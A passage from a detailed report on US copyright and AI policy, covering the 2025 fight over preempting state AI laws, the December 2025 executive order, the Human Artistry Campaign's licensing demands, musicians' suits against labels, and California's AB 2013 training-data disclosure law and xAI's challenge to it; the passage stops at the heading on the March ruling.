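The letter's most specific argument was that creators would find it "difficult or impossible to prove this theft has occurred" if states could not make AI companies disclose their training material. State disclosure laws could therefore help creators bring federal copyright claims. But California's disclosure law did not apply until January 2026, so in May 2025 creators could not yet point to a case it had helped them win.

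The campaign also objected to the order in which Congress was acting. The letter argued that Congress usually sets a baseline of federal protection before it displaces state rules, and that this bill set none. The signatories accepted that national rules can protect people wherever they live and give businesses certainty, but asked Congress to pass the federal protection first.

Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, also wrote that states should be free to act until Congress passed its own preemptive laws, such as the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas. She praised Arkansas for protecting its residents from AI copyright infringement, though section 301 of the Copyright Act leaves states very little room to do that.

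Other creators' groups also objected when the push for preemption resumed in the autumn. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) listed deepfakes, fraud and "intellectual property theft" among the harms that states were trying to prevent. It also warned against repeating the 1990s, when, in the guild's view, lawmakers gave up digital accountability for innovation. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2025) called the December order a "free pass" for AI developers to exploit creators' intellectual property.

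The voice actors had more to lose than the directors because federal copyright protects films but not voices, so voice actors depend heavily on state laws like Tennessee's. Both groups overstated their case when they suggested that blocking state laws would free companies to take copyrighted work, because states could not have forbidden that copying anyway.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption first pointed to the cost of compliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* gathers endorsements from business groups. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, wrote that complying with a patchwork of state rules had become a complete barrier to entry for companies on a "paper-thin budget." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce expected small businesses to suffer most.

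This is a reasonable argument. Reading a new law and changing a product to comply costs roughly the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, and Google can afford lawyers in every state. If fifty states write different rules, the largest companies may face less competition. But none of the endorsements includes a figure for the cost, and the strength of the argument depends on how large it is.

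There were also fewer state laws than some supporters implied. R Street referred to over 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up" across the country, but that is about the number of bills state legislators introduced in 2025, and most bills fail. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was more careful when Trump signed the December order. He said states had over 1,000 bills under way and had passed more than 100, and that a quarter of the bills were in California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

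The second argument was competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the contest as "pass/fail", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025), and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned that state laws could make American companies less competitive. If falling slightly behind in AI would severely harm national security, even modest delays would matter. But the argument needs evidence that state laws cause such delays, and it is hard to see how a Tennessee singer's right to stop a fake song would slow the development of a frontier model.

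Both arguments support a single set of rules better than they support a moratorium, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them. Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress time. The Consumer Technology Association wanted "space" for a national framework, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, preferred getting regulation right to getting it fast. But a company already free of state rules has much less reason to help pass federal rules. Cruz's version might not have ended the patchwork of state laws, because California could have declined the $500 million programme and kept its own.

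Of the laws creators care about, disclosure laws have the strongest case for a national rule. A developer usually has one set of training data for a model that it sells everywhere, so preparing a different report for every state would be wasteful. A good federal disclosure law would also help creators more than a Californian one. But the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing its law without requiring any disclosure itself.

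### From the defence bill to an executive order

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, proposed directing federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In November, Majority Leader Steve Scalise disclosed that House Republicans wanted to try again to block state AI laws by putting a ban in the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential and often attaches unrelated measures to it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, quotes Trump urging Congress to put a single federal standard in the defence bill or pass it separately, so that China would not catch up.

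Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors objected. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) adds that it was never clear what the text would have been, so it is unknown whether the measure would have exempted voice laws, as the June compromise tried to do.

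The White House had been preparing an executive order as an alternative. A draft leaked in November, while the defence bill was still under negotiation, and already included the lawsuits and funding restrictions in the final version. Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz beside him. Bloomberg Government describes the order as the result of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the investor a16z.

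### What the order told officials to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gives instructions to several parts of the government.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. It suggests two legal grounds, the interstate commerce argument and conflicts with existing federal regulations, and lets the attorney general look for others.

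The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. The order's example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to give false results. Listing a law does not invalidate it, but can lead to a lawsuit or cost the state money.

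States with listed laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from the same broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use. These funds are what remains of a state's allocation once it has met its main goals for building networks. Other departments had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that had such a law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money. In *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, the lawyers Simon, Levi and colleagues expected courts to examine whether the Constitution allows such conditions. Even so, a legislature deciding whether to pass a new AI law would have to consider the risk to the state's grants.

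The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees telecommunications, also had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It did not have to begin until the Commerce Department had published its list. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a state cannot order a company to deceive its customers when federal law forbids deception. Simon and colleagues doubted whether Congress had given the agencies enough authority to override state law in these ways.

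Finally, the order required two White House advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws, which led to the framework of March 2026. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or how state governments buy and use AI. The November draft lacked these exceptions. The order allows further exceptions for "other topics" but does not name voice or likeness, so creators did worse than in the June compromise, which at least mentioned both.

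The exceptions restrict only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The order does not apply them to the task force, the Commerce Department's list or the grant conditions. Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not target child safety laws, but the order does not contain that promise.

### What the order says about copyright

Copyright appears once, in the opening statement of purpose. The goals listed there for the national framework include protecting children, preventing censorship, ensuring that "copyrights are respected" and safeguarding communities. The section on what the advisers are to draft does not mention copyright.

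Simon and colleagues called the reference "passing, but important" and thought it was probably about AI training. They contrasted it with Trump's remark, made around the release of the AI Action Plan, that an AI programme could not succeed if it had to pay for every article and book. They left open whether Trump had changed his position.

The phrase does not commit the administration to anything that AI companies would oppose. A company that trains on a novel without a licence infringes the author's copyright only if training is not fair use. OpenAI and the Human Artistry Campaign could both endorse the sentence while disagreeing about whether such training is legal.

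### Which protections the order could reach

| Protection for creators | Source | What the order could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suing a developer for copying works without a licence | Federal copyright law | Nothing |
| California's duty to disclose training data | State AI law | Lawsuit, loss of grants, or a federal standard that overrides it |
| Tennessee's right in voice and likeness | State publicity law | Lawsuit or loss of grants |
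| A contract that forbids AI training | State contract law | Very little, since contract law is not an AI law |

Of the campaign's demands, disclosure was the most exposed to the order. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for unconstitutional state disclosure requirements and asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider replacing state requirements with a federal standard. However, it does not treat every disclosure law as a problem, and a federal standard could require developers to reveal more than California does. The order does not specify what the standard should contain or whether it should cover training data.

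Tennessee's ELVIS Act was in less danger. The order's objection to altering truthful outputs hardly applies to it, because a cloned voice that passes for the real singer is deceptive. An argument about interstate commerce is easier to imagine, since the Act could make a Californian company liable for software it also sells in Tennessee. But nothing in the order singles out voice laws, and suing Tennessee would have meant a fight with Blackburn and other Republicans who had just defended the Act.

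The right to sue for unlicensed copying is federal, so the order could not override it. To change what developers owe creators for training, the administration would have to persuade Congress to amend the Copyright Act or persuade the courts that training is fair use.

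## What the campaign asked for in January 2026

Six weeks after Trump signed the order, the Human Artistry Campaign started advertising against unlicensed AI training. It feared that Congress would change copyright law. A notice published shortly before the launch, script.ie's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026), warned that some in Congress were considering proposals to exempt AI training from copyright.

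### The launch and the statement

The coalition dates from 2023, when it presented its principles at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. The announcement by the RIAA, the trade body for American record companies, listed respect for artists and their personas, transparency, and adherence to existing copyright law. By March 2026 the coalition had more than 180 members, including the RIAA, the Authors Guild and the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), so it represents both companies that own recordings and the musicians who play on them.

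*The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over AI training, was a partner in the new campaign and ran its advertisement. Other news organisations ran full-page ads, and the Authors Guild told its members they might see the same message at their local bus station. Supporters posted a banner of static on social media. Moiya McTier, the campaign's senior adviser, said in the launch text printed in Allegro that the static stood for a future "bland and devoid of human creativity".

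The signatories included the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, the band R.E.M. and the novelists George Saunders and Jodi Picoult. Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff in the Anthropic case, also signed, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). That article put the number of creators at nearly 800, while PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026), published the same day, put it at more than 700. By March the total was over 1,000, including organisations.

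The statement they signed accuses Big Tech of "trying to change the law so they can keep stealing American artistry" and calls this "theft on a grand scale". It also praises AI companies that have taken the "responsible, ethical route" of licensing deals and partnerships, as Complete Music Update (2026) reported. *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026), an essay critical of the campaign, points out that the advertisement contains no policy or legislative agenda. The three demands come from the longer launch text.

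### Who would grant a licence, and for what

According to the launch text, licensing defines the authorised uses of a work and pays creators for them, and "other uses are not permitted". The text calls for "free market licensing", which means owners and developers would negotiate the price and either could refuse a deal.

The text refers to paying creators, but under copyright law permission comes from the copyright owner, usually the studio for a film and the label for a major-label recording. A song has a separate copyright from its recording, and co-writers may share it. *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid, and the Rights* (2026), from the musicians' rights blog The Trichordist, explains that any co-owner can generally grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others. One songwriter could therefore let a developer train on a song over a co-writer's objection, and the co-writer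 would have little chance of winning a lawsuit.

The launch text does not list the uses a licence should cover. A developer might want to train a single model on a work, or every model it ever builds. It might also want to quote the work to users, or let them request something that sounds like a particular artist. An owner could reasonably agree to some of these uses and refuse others.

The music deals cover more than training. Universal Music Group settled its copyright case against the song generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed platform with it. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reports that Udio's service will let fans generate covers, remixes and new tracks based on artists who have opted in. A label may not own all the rights such a service needs. The Trichordist argues that owning a recording of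 a guitarist does not let the label license the guitarist's name or identity, which state publicity laws protect separately.

The Trichordist warns musicians about contracts titled "licence" in which they promise never to sue the developer, even after the licence expires, or give up all claims over past training. A musician who signs one has mostly sold the developer protection from lawsuits, so the contract may not really be a licence. The campaign cites the number of licensing deals as proof that the market works, but such deals would add to that number while leaving musicians with less control than before.

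### A "healthy enforcement environment"

The demand for enforcement takes up half a sentence. The launch text says that licensing and "a healthy enforcement environment" help to thwart misinformation, deepfakes and low-quality AI material. It does not identify who should do the enforcing or what the penalties should be. Several quite different policies would fit the phrase:

- Congress leaves the law alone and owners sue under it.
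- Developers have to disclose their training data, so that owners can find out whether they have a case.
- Owners who never registered their works become eligible for statutory damages.
- AI companies have to remove infringing output when an owner complains.
- Prosecutors bring criminal cases, which federal law already allows for wilful infringement for profit.

Large copyright owners could do fairly well under the first policy. A publisher with registered books and its own lawyers can already threaten a developer with very large damages, as the Anthropic settlement showed. A freelance photographer who never registered a picture can usually claim only an actual loss or the infringer's profits from the picture, and proving either could cost more than the picture ever earned. Healthy enforcement for that photographer would require a new law on damages, which the campaign did not request in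 its launch text.

The vagueness probably helped the coalition agree on a text. It also means Congress could pass almost any copyright measure and say it had met the demand.

### Two kinds of opt-out

The third demand is that creators "must also retain the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether". The word "retain" implies that they already have this right, which is true only if training requires a licence.

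Under the licence-first rule the campaign wants, developers have to leave an amateur photographer's pictures alone until she agrees to a licence, even if she has never thought about AI. Under a rule that permits training unless the owner objects, they can use the pictures until she finds out and refuses in a form their software can read, a technical problem that has come up under the EU's rules. The second rule shifts the work of finding the other party from developers to owners, most of whom will never do it.

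Under a licence-first rule, anyone who refuses to sell a licence is already out, so the demand for an opt-out matters only where somebody else could agree on the creator's behalf. Congress might impose a compulsory licence, which owners cannot refuse. A collecting society might license every work in its field except those whose owners withdraw. A publisher that holds the rights might sell them without asking the author, as Wiley did.

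The launch text gives the right to "creators", not to copyright owners. Read literally, it would let a novelist veto a deal that the publisher wanted, or a drummer block a label from licensing an album. US copyright law gives no such veto to a creator who has signed the rights away, and free market licensing would not create one. The coalition's record companies would also lose money from such a veto, so they may read the sentence differently.

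Other groups have asked for the veto more explicitly. In June 2026 a coalition including EMMA, the European Music Managers Alliance, published an open letter in response to AI deals made by labels and publishers. In a summary quoted by Complete Music Update (2026), EMMA demands that artists and songwriters have the right to say "no" to the use of their music in AI systems. The signatories therefore wanted to be able to refuse labels and publishers, their own business partners.

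### Refusing a model that already exists

An owner who refuses permission can stop a developer from making new copies. Removing a work from a model already trained on it is much harder. The Trichordist compares it to taking the eggs out of a baked cake. Training on a song slightly changes a very large number of the model's weights, and training on other songs changes the same ones, so there is no separate file to delete.

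Machine unlearning is the field that tries to solve this problem. The reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the work, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights so that the model relies less on the work or is less likely to reproduce it. According to the Trichordist, researchers have had some success, but no widely accepted method can guarantee that every trace of a recording is gone from the largest music models. A developer can also block outputs that resemble the work too closely, but this hides what the model learned without removing it.

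Contracts can make removal easier if the parties plan for it. A developer could train one part of a system on a separate set of licensed recordings and later rebuild only that part. The Trichordist advises musicians to ask about this, and about who would pay, before they sign. It also warns that some agreements require retraining only a limited number of times a year. If an agreement requires it twice a year, a song could stay in the product for up to six months after its owner withdrew it.

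Refusal would therefore take effect slowly, as developers replace old models with new ones. It would not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded.

Refusal also protects an individual from competition less than the campaign implies. A model trained on millions of songs would sound almost the same without any one of them, and it could learn a genre from the musicians who agreed. Refusal can protect someone with a very distinctive voice or style, but it helps most creators mainly when many of them refuse together, because developers may then have to offer better terms.

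### Is the copying illegal?

The launch text calls the copying "illegal mass harvesting" and an "illegal intellectual property grab". At the time, that description was accurate for some copying and unproven for the rest. Judge Alsup had refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library, but he and Judge Chhabria had ruled that the training in their cases was fair use. Piracy claims continued against other companies. IPWatchdog describes an October 2025 suit in which professors Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik accuse Apple of training on the pirated Books3 collection.

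The federal government also treated the legality of training as an open question. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) told a court in New York that the country has "a strong interest" in whether training on written works is fair use.

The campaign says the licensing deals prove "that these companies know the law and recognize the market". This argument is weak, because a company that believes its copying is legal may still pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get better files. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission before parodying "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court refused to hold that against the group in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), reasoning that the request might simply have been an attempt to avoid litigation.

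An anonymous commenter on IPWatchdog's report thought the deals hurt the campaign's case because they show that a licensing market can survive while other companies train without paying. The deals don't prove this, because the threat of lawsuits may be why the buyers keep paying.

### Does unlicensed training endanger creative jobs?

The launch text warns that American creators "soon won't be able to afford to continue producing original works", but gives no figures. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a student policy brief from Duke University, repeats a forecast that AI-generated music could put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a loss of €4 billion a year. This is a projection, so it is poor evidence that the harm has begun.

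The campaign's claim also conflates unlicensed training with competition from AI music as causes of harm to musicians. AI songs may well take work from musicians, but a licensed song generator can take the same work, since a company that needs thirty seconds of background music does not care whether the developer paid for its training data. When the major labels sued Udio and its competitor Suno in 2024, they complained that the generators were "replacing the work of human artists" and diluting the royalties paid to them. Universal and Warner later licensed their catalogues to generators that could still do both.

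Licensing could still help. It would raise the cost of AI music a little and give some of the money to people who lose work, if the owners pass it on. It would also let artists refuse to help build a competitor. But anyone who claims that the lack of a licence is what destroys jobs has to show that a model trained only on licensed music would do noticeably less damage. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to make the same comparison for books.

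### Does it risk model collapse?

Model collapse is the deterioration of AI models that learn from the output of earlier models. Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in every million words of human writing, and a model produces a million words at the correct frequencies, there is about a 37 percent chance that the word will not appear. If it is missing, a second model that learns only from that text will never use it, and neither will any later model in the chain. Errors also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

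Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on the first model's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round.

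That exception matters because developers do not normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each round with adding new synthetic data to the existing data. For linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data, they calculated how the error grows in each case. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after a hundred rounds it is a hundred times as large. If the data accumulates, the rounds add 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the original error. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language and image models.

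A less reassuring theoretical paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), found that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data, such as 1 percent, can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The result assumes that nobody filters or corrects the data, but developers do filter it, and they deliberately train on synthetic text they have checked, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Leading models continued to improve through 2026.

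Model collapse is therefore a real effect, but developers have ways to avoid it, and the campaign's text makes it sound much more likely than the research suggests. The campaign's argument about incentives is better. If fewer people can earn a living from journalism or fiction, there will be less new human work to train models on, and old archives don't contain next year's news. But a licence requirement would prevent that only if the fees were high enough to keep people writing.

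### "Precision, Not Panic" and the reply

In an essay of 20 February 2026, Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge asked what exactly the theft was supposed to be. If it was scraping public websites, they wrote, the questions are about consent and access controls. If it was training, the questions are whether the use is transformative and whether it replaces the original in the market. If it was the output, the questions are how often models reproduce protected work and how to stop that without banning legitimate tools. They cited Alsup's ruling as an example of the distinctions missing from the phrase "theft — plain and simple".

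Hogg and Garcia also distrusted the organisations behind the campaign. In 2007 Universal Music made YouTube remove a family's half-minute video of their dancing toddler because a Prince song was faintly audible. The company used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), under which websites take down material when an owner sends a notice. The dispute lasted until a federal appeals court ruled that owners must consider fair use before sending such notices. A record label also used the law against a lecture by the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig because it included short music clips. Hogg and Garcia expected any new enforcement system for AI to hit small creators first, as they thought the DMCA had.

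Much of the essay is about the NO FAKES Act, the digital replica bill, which the essay describes as the coalition's main lobbying interest. It warns that the bill's takedown system would lead to the removal of authentic recordings. It also objects to the bill's treatment of a person's voice and likeness as property that people can license for up to ten years, and argues that this would mostly benefit entertainment companies.

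Hogg and Garcia predicted that a licensing requirement for training would favour the largest companies on both sides, because big labels and publishers have catalogues to sell and big technology companies can afford them. They thought small labels, start-ups and working artists would be left out. They preferred action against outputs that infringe, more transparency, and an openness to "all forms of compensation". They did not say what those forms would be or who would pay.

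The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and had joined the campaign, replied in IPWatchdog on 11 March. It mocked the authors for needing 1,300 words to answer a three-word slogan and called their organisations proxies for "Big AI", but neither remark rebuts their argument. Its complaint about their evidence was fairer, since the takedown examples dated from 2007 and 2014. It also pointed out that the campaign was about AI training, so the NO FAKES Act was mostly irrelevant. The Alliance has no formal position on that bill, but it objected to the suggestion that only performers need protection from deepfakes, because fraudsters also clone the voices of ordinary people's relatives.

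Its best argument was that if training needs no licence, independent artists have "nothing to offer in a negotiation" and no control over the use of their work. The Alliance added that licensing independent work on a large scale was an old problem with several practical solutions, which it did not name, and that developers were delaying these by insisting on free use.

The Alliance is right about control, because even an artist who never receives a cent from licensing is better off with a right to refuse. Hogg and Garcia are more convincing about money. A licensing requirement obliges developers to pay copyright owners, but how much of that money reaches artists depends on contracts they often signed when they had little bargaining power. EFF, a digital rights group, compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money.

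### The musicians' suit over licence income

Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* reports that the AFM sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio "without compensation or credit". Yet music ought to be the easiest field in which to pay the right people. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that the business has built an economy around working out who owns each piece and who contributed to it.

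The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) represents session players and other musicians who perform on recordings that the labels own, so it cannot rely on copyright. Its claim depends on Article 21 of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, its contract with the major labels. The AFM says that this article requires a label to notify the union and pay the musicians when the label puts a recording to a "new use" that the contract does not otherwise cover, and that training an AI model is such a use.

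Universal reads the article more narrowly, as "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". On this reading, a label owes money for a new use only if another AFM agreement already sets a rate for it, as one might for putting an album track in a film. No agreement sets a rate for AI training, so Universal would owe nothing. Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", since the two sides were already negotiating the next contract.

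The labels' earlier statements embarrass them but do not settle what Article 21 means. Universal had described its Udio settlement as a commitment to do right by its artists and songwriters, and Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the Suno deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone". A court could think the musicians deserve a share and still find that their contract does not provide one.

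The AFM filed an amended complaint on 24 July against Universal and two Warner labels, Warner Records and Atlantic. Universal and Warner asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss it. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reported in mid-September that he was considering the motions. If the case continues, the labels may have to reveal the terms of their AI deals and which recordings they handed over. If the case fails, the musicians will have to win their share in bargaining.

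The suit divides the coalition behind "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which includes both the AFM and the RIAA. The RIAA represents Universal and Warner and coordinated their original suits against Suno and Udio. In March, less than three months before the AFM sued, the Copyright Alliance wrote that individual creators and creative companies "have never been more united".

The bargaining began in Los Angeles on 13 January, nine days before the campaign's launch, and the AFM made "Consent, Compensation, and Credit" for AI training one of its two priorities (AFM, 2026). On 20 October it started a separate public campaign, "Human Made, Human Paid", directed at the labels. The union's demands include a right for musicians to approve or refuse the use of their recordings in training, and payment from licensing deals (Labor Heritage Foundation, *‘Human Made, Human Paid’*, 2026). The union planned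 to resume negotiations with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records on 3 November (AFM, *Human Made Human Paid*, 2026).

Film directors are in a similar position, because studios own the films. The Trichordist quotes Christopher Nolan, president of the Directors Guild of America, saying in November that the guild was focused on holding studios to account for protecting their copyrights. Directors depend on studios to stop unlicensed training and not to sell licences that would harm directors.

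These disputes are likely to become more common as licensing grows. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) cites a WPI Economics count of 274 commercial deals between AI developers and the creative industries. In their June letter, the music managers and their allies asked for every deal to specify the percentages that go to the creator, the label or publisher, and the AI company. The launch text of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" has no such requirement. The campaign asks developers to pay and leaves the creators and companies that signed the text to divide the money.

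### The campaign after the launch

In July 2026 IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, proposed icons that show whether and how someone used AI to make a recording. McTier welcomed the proposal on behalf of the Human Artistry Campaign, saying that "transparency is a core Human Artistry principle". The icons could help listeners who prefer human musicians to find them, but a musician who wanted to know whether a developer had trained on a particular recording would still need the kind of disclosure law that the coalition had defended against preemption in 2025.

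## State AI laws in court, 2026

California's AB 2013, the disclosure law that creators' groups had defended against preemption, took effect on 1 January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block it three days earlier. In April the Justice Department joined a different xAI suit, against a Colorado anti-discrimination law that does little for creators.

### Who has to publish, and what

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, even if users pay nothing. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) notes that the law exempts neither small companies nor developers who let anyone download their model's weights. Fine-tuning another company's model can count as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the model does. The law therefore reaches well beyond the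 big laboratories, and the writing tool QuillBot, for example, has a page called *AI Models and Training Data* that follows the statute's questions.

The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, and developers must update their documentation before each new release or substantial modification. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

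Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve topics, of which five matter most to a copyright owner:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- whether they include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
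- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
- when the developer first used them.

The rest concern the data's purpose, size and type, personal and consumer information, cleaning, and the use of synthetic data.

The statute sets no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law and noted that the attorney general's office had not yet explained how detailed a summary must be. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce compliance, according to Popular AI.

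### What a copyright owner can learn

If a summary named a website and the years of collection, an illustrator who suspects that the company trained on her drawings could check whether they were on that site at the time. She could not confirm that the company used any particular drawing, because the law does not require a list of works. The answer about copyright is even less useful. Nearly every developer will answer yes, because almost any recent picture or article on the web is under copyright.

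The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup gives the example of a developer that gets several datasets from a data broker. If a bare list of sources satisfies the law, the developer might disclose very little about who owned or supplied each dataset. The firm thinks a single summary covering all the datasets arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose, but the largest developers have published roughly that.

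OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the topics one by one. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the two, and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* checks Anthropic's answers against the statute.

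| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where public data comes from | Does not explain how it collects it | A general-purpose web crawler |
| Amount of data | Trillions of tokens (small units of text or other data) | Billions of tokens |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | May include material under other people's rights |
| When collected | From about 2018, still continuing | Refers readers to the document for each model |
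| When first used | 2021 | No date |
| Datasets named | None | None |

Some of these answers are puzzling. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to the systems that the law covers. Johnston checked the Claude Opus 4.7 document that Anthropic referred to and found no collection dates. He also thought "billions" was far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

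The most serious gap Johnston found concerns books. Anthropic's summary describes web crawling and commercial arrangements with other companies, but does not mention the printed books the company bought and scanned or the pirate libraries it used. Authors learned about Anthropic's library because they sued. Johnston, who is sympathetic to the industry on fair use, still thought the summary fell short of the legal minimum, though he rated it possibly the best of its kind.

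Litigation is also a limited source of information, available only to copyright owners who can afford to sue. Owners suing Meta complained that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

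A second California bill would come closer to what creators want. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let a copyright owner sue a developer that failed to provide a required notice or list of materials. The owner could claim $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, plus lawyers' fees. For someone whose single photograph was used without a license, that could be worth more than the copyright claim.

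OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged state lawmakers in December 2025 not to require AI developers to tell copyright owners whether their works were in a training set. He cited OpenAI's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including its contract with the Associated Press (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*, 2025). That cooperation does not help an owner who has no contract and wants to know whether to ask for one.

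### Why xAI objects

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has since become SpaceXAI, asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January. This would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) attacks the law on grounds of property, free speech and vagueness.

The property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The Supreme Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are valuable because competitors do not know them. It gives the example of training a model on legal documents, where everyone knows to use the courts' own websites. A developer that finds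 a less obvious source may build a better model, but loses that advantage once its rivals learn where to look. Because publishing a trade secret destroys it, xAI compares compulsory disclosure to the government seizing its property.

This claim has some support because the law reaches back to 2022. Sokhansanj explains that courts ask whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information, and AB 2013 did not exist then. But xAI also has to show that the law would make it reveal an actual secret, and it had already posted a limited summary that it said revealed none. If California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying harms it.

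The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. Many creators would share that objection, but it is weaker in law than it sounds, because a trade secret can consist of information about things a company doesn't own, such as a list of its customers. Courts have also protected novel combinations of public information.

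The free speech claim is that California is forcing xAI to speak. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship, but how strictly depends on the kind of speech:

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a close fit between the law and that interest | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge |
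| The *Zauderer* test, for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | It is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California's supporters |

xAI argues that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint and should therefore face strict scrutiny. It cites the law's exemptions and a legislative analysis expressing the hope that disclosure would help to "identify and mitigate biases". Sokhansanj found the exemptions argument weak because exempting military and security systems does not favour any opinion.

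Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. The law does not define "dataset" or specify how detailed a high-level summary should be, so a cautious company might disclose more than it has to.

### The ruling of 4 March

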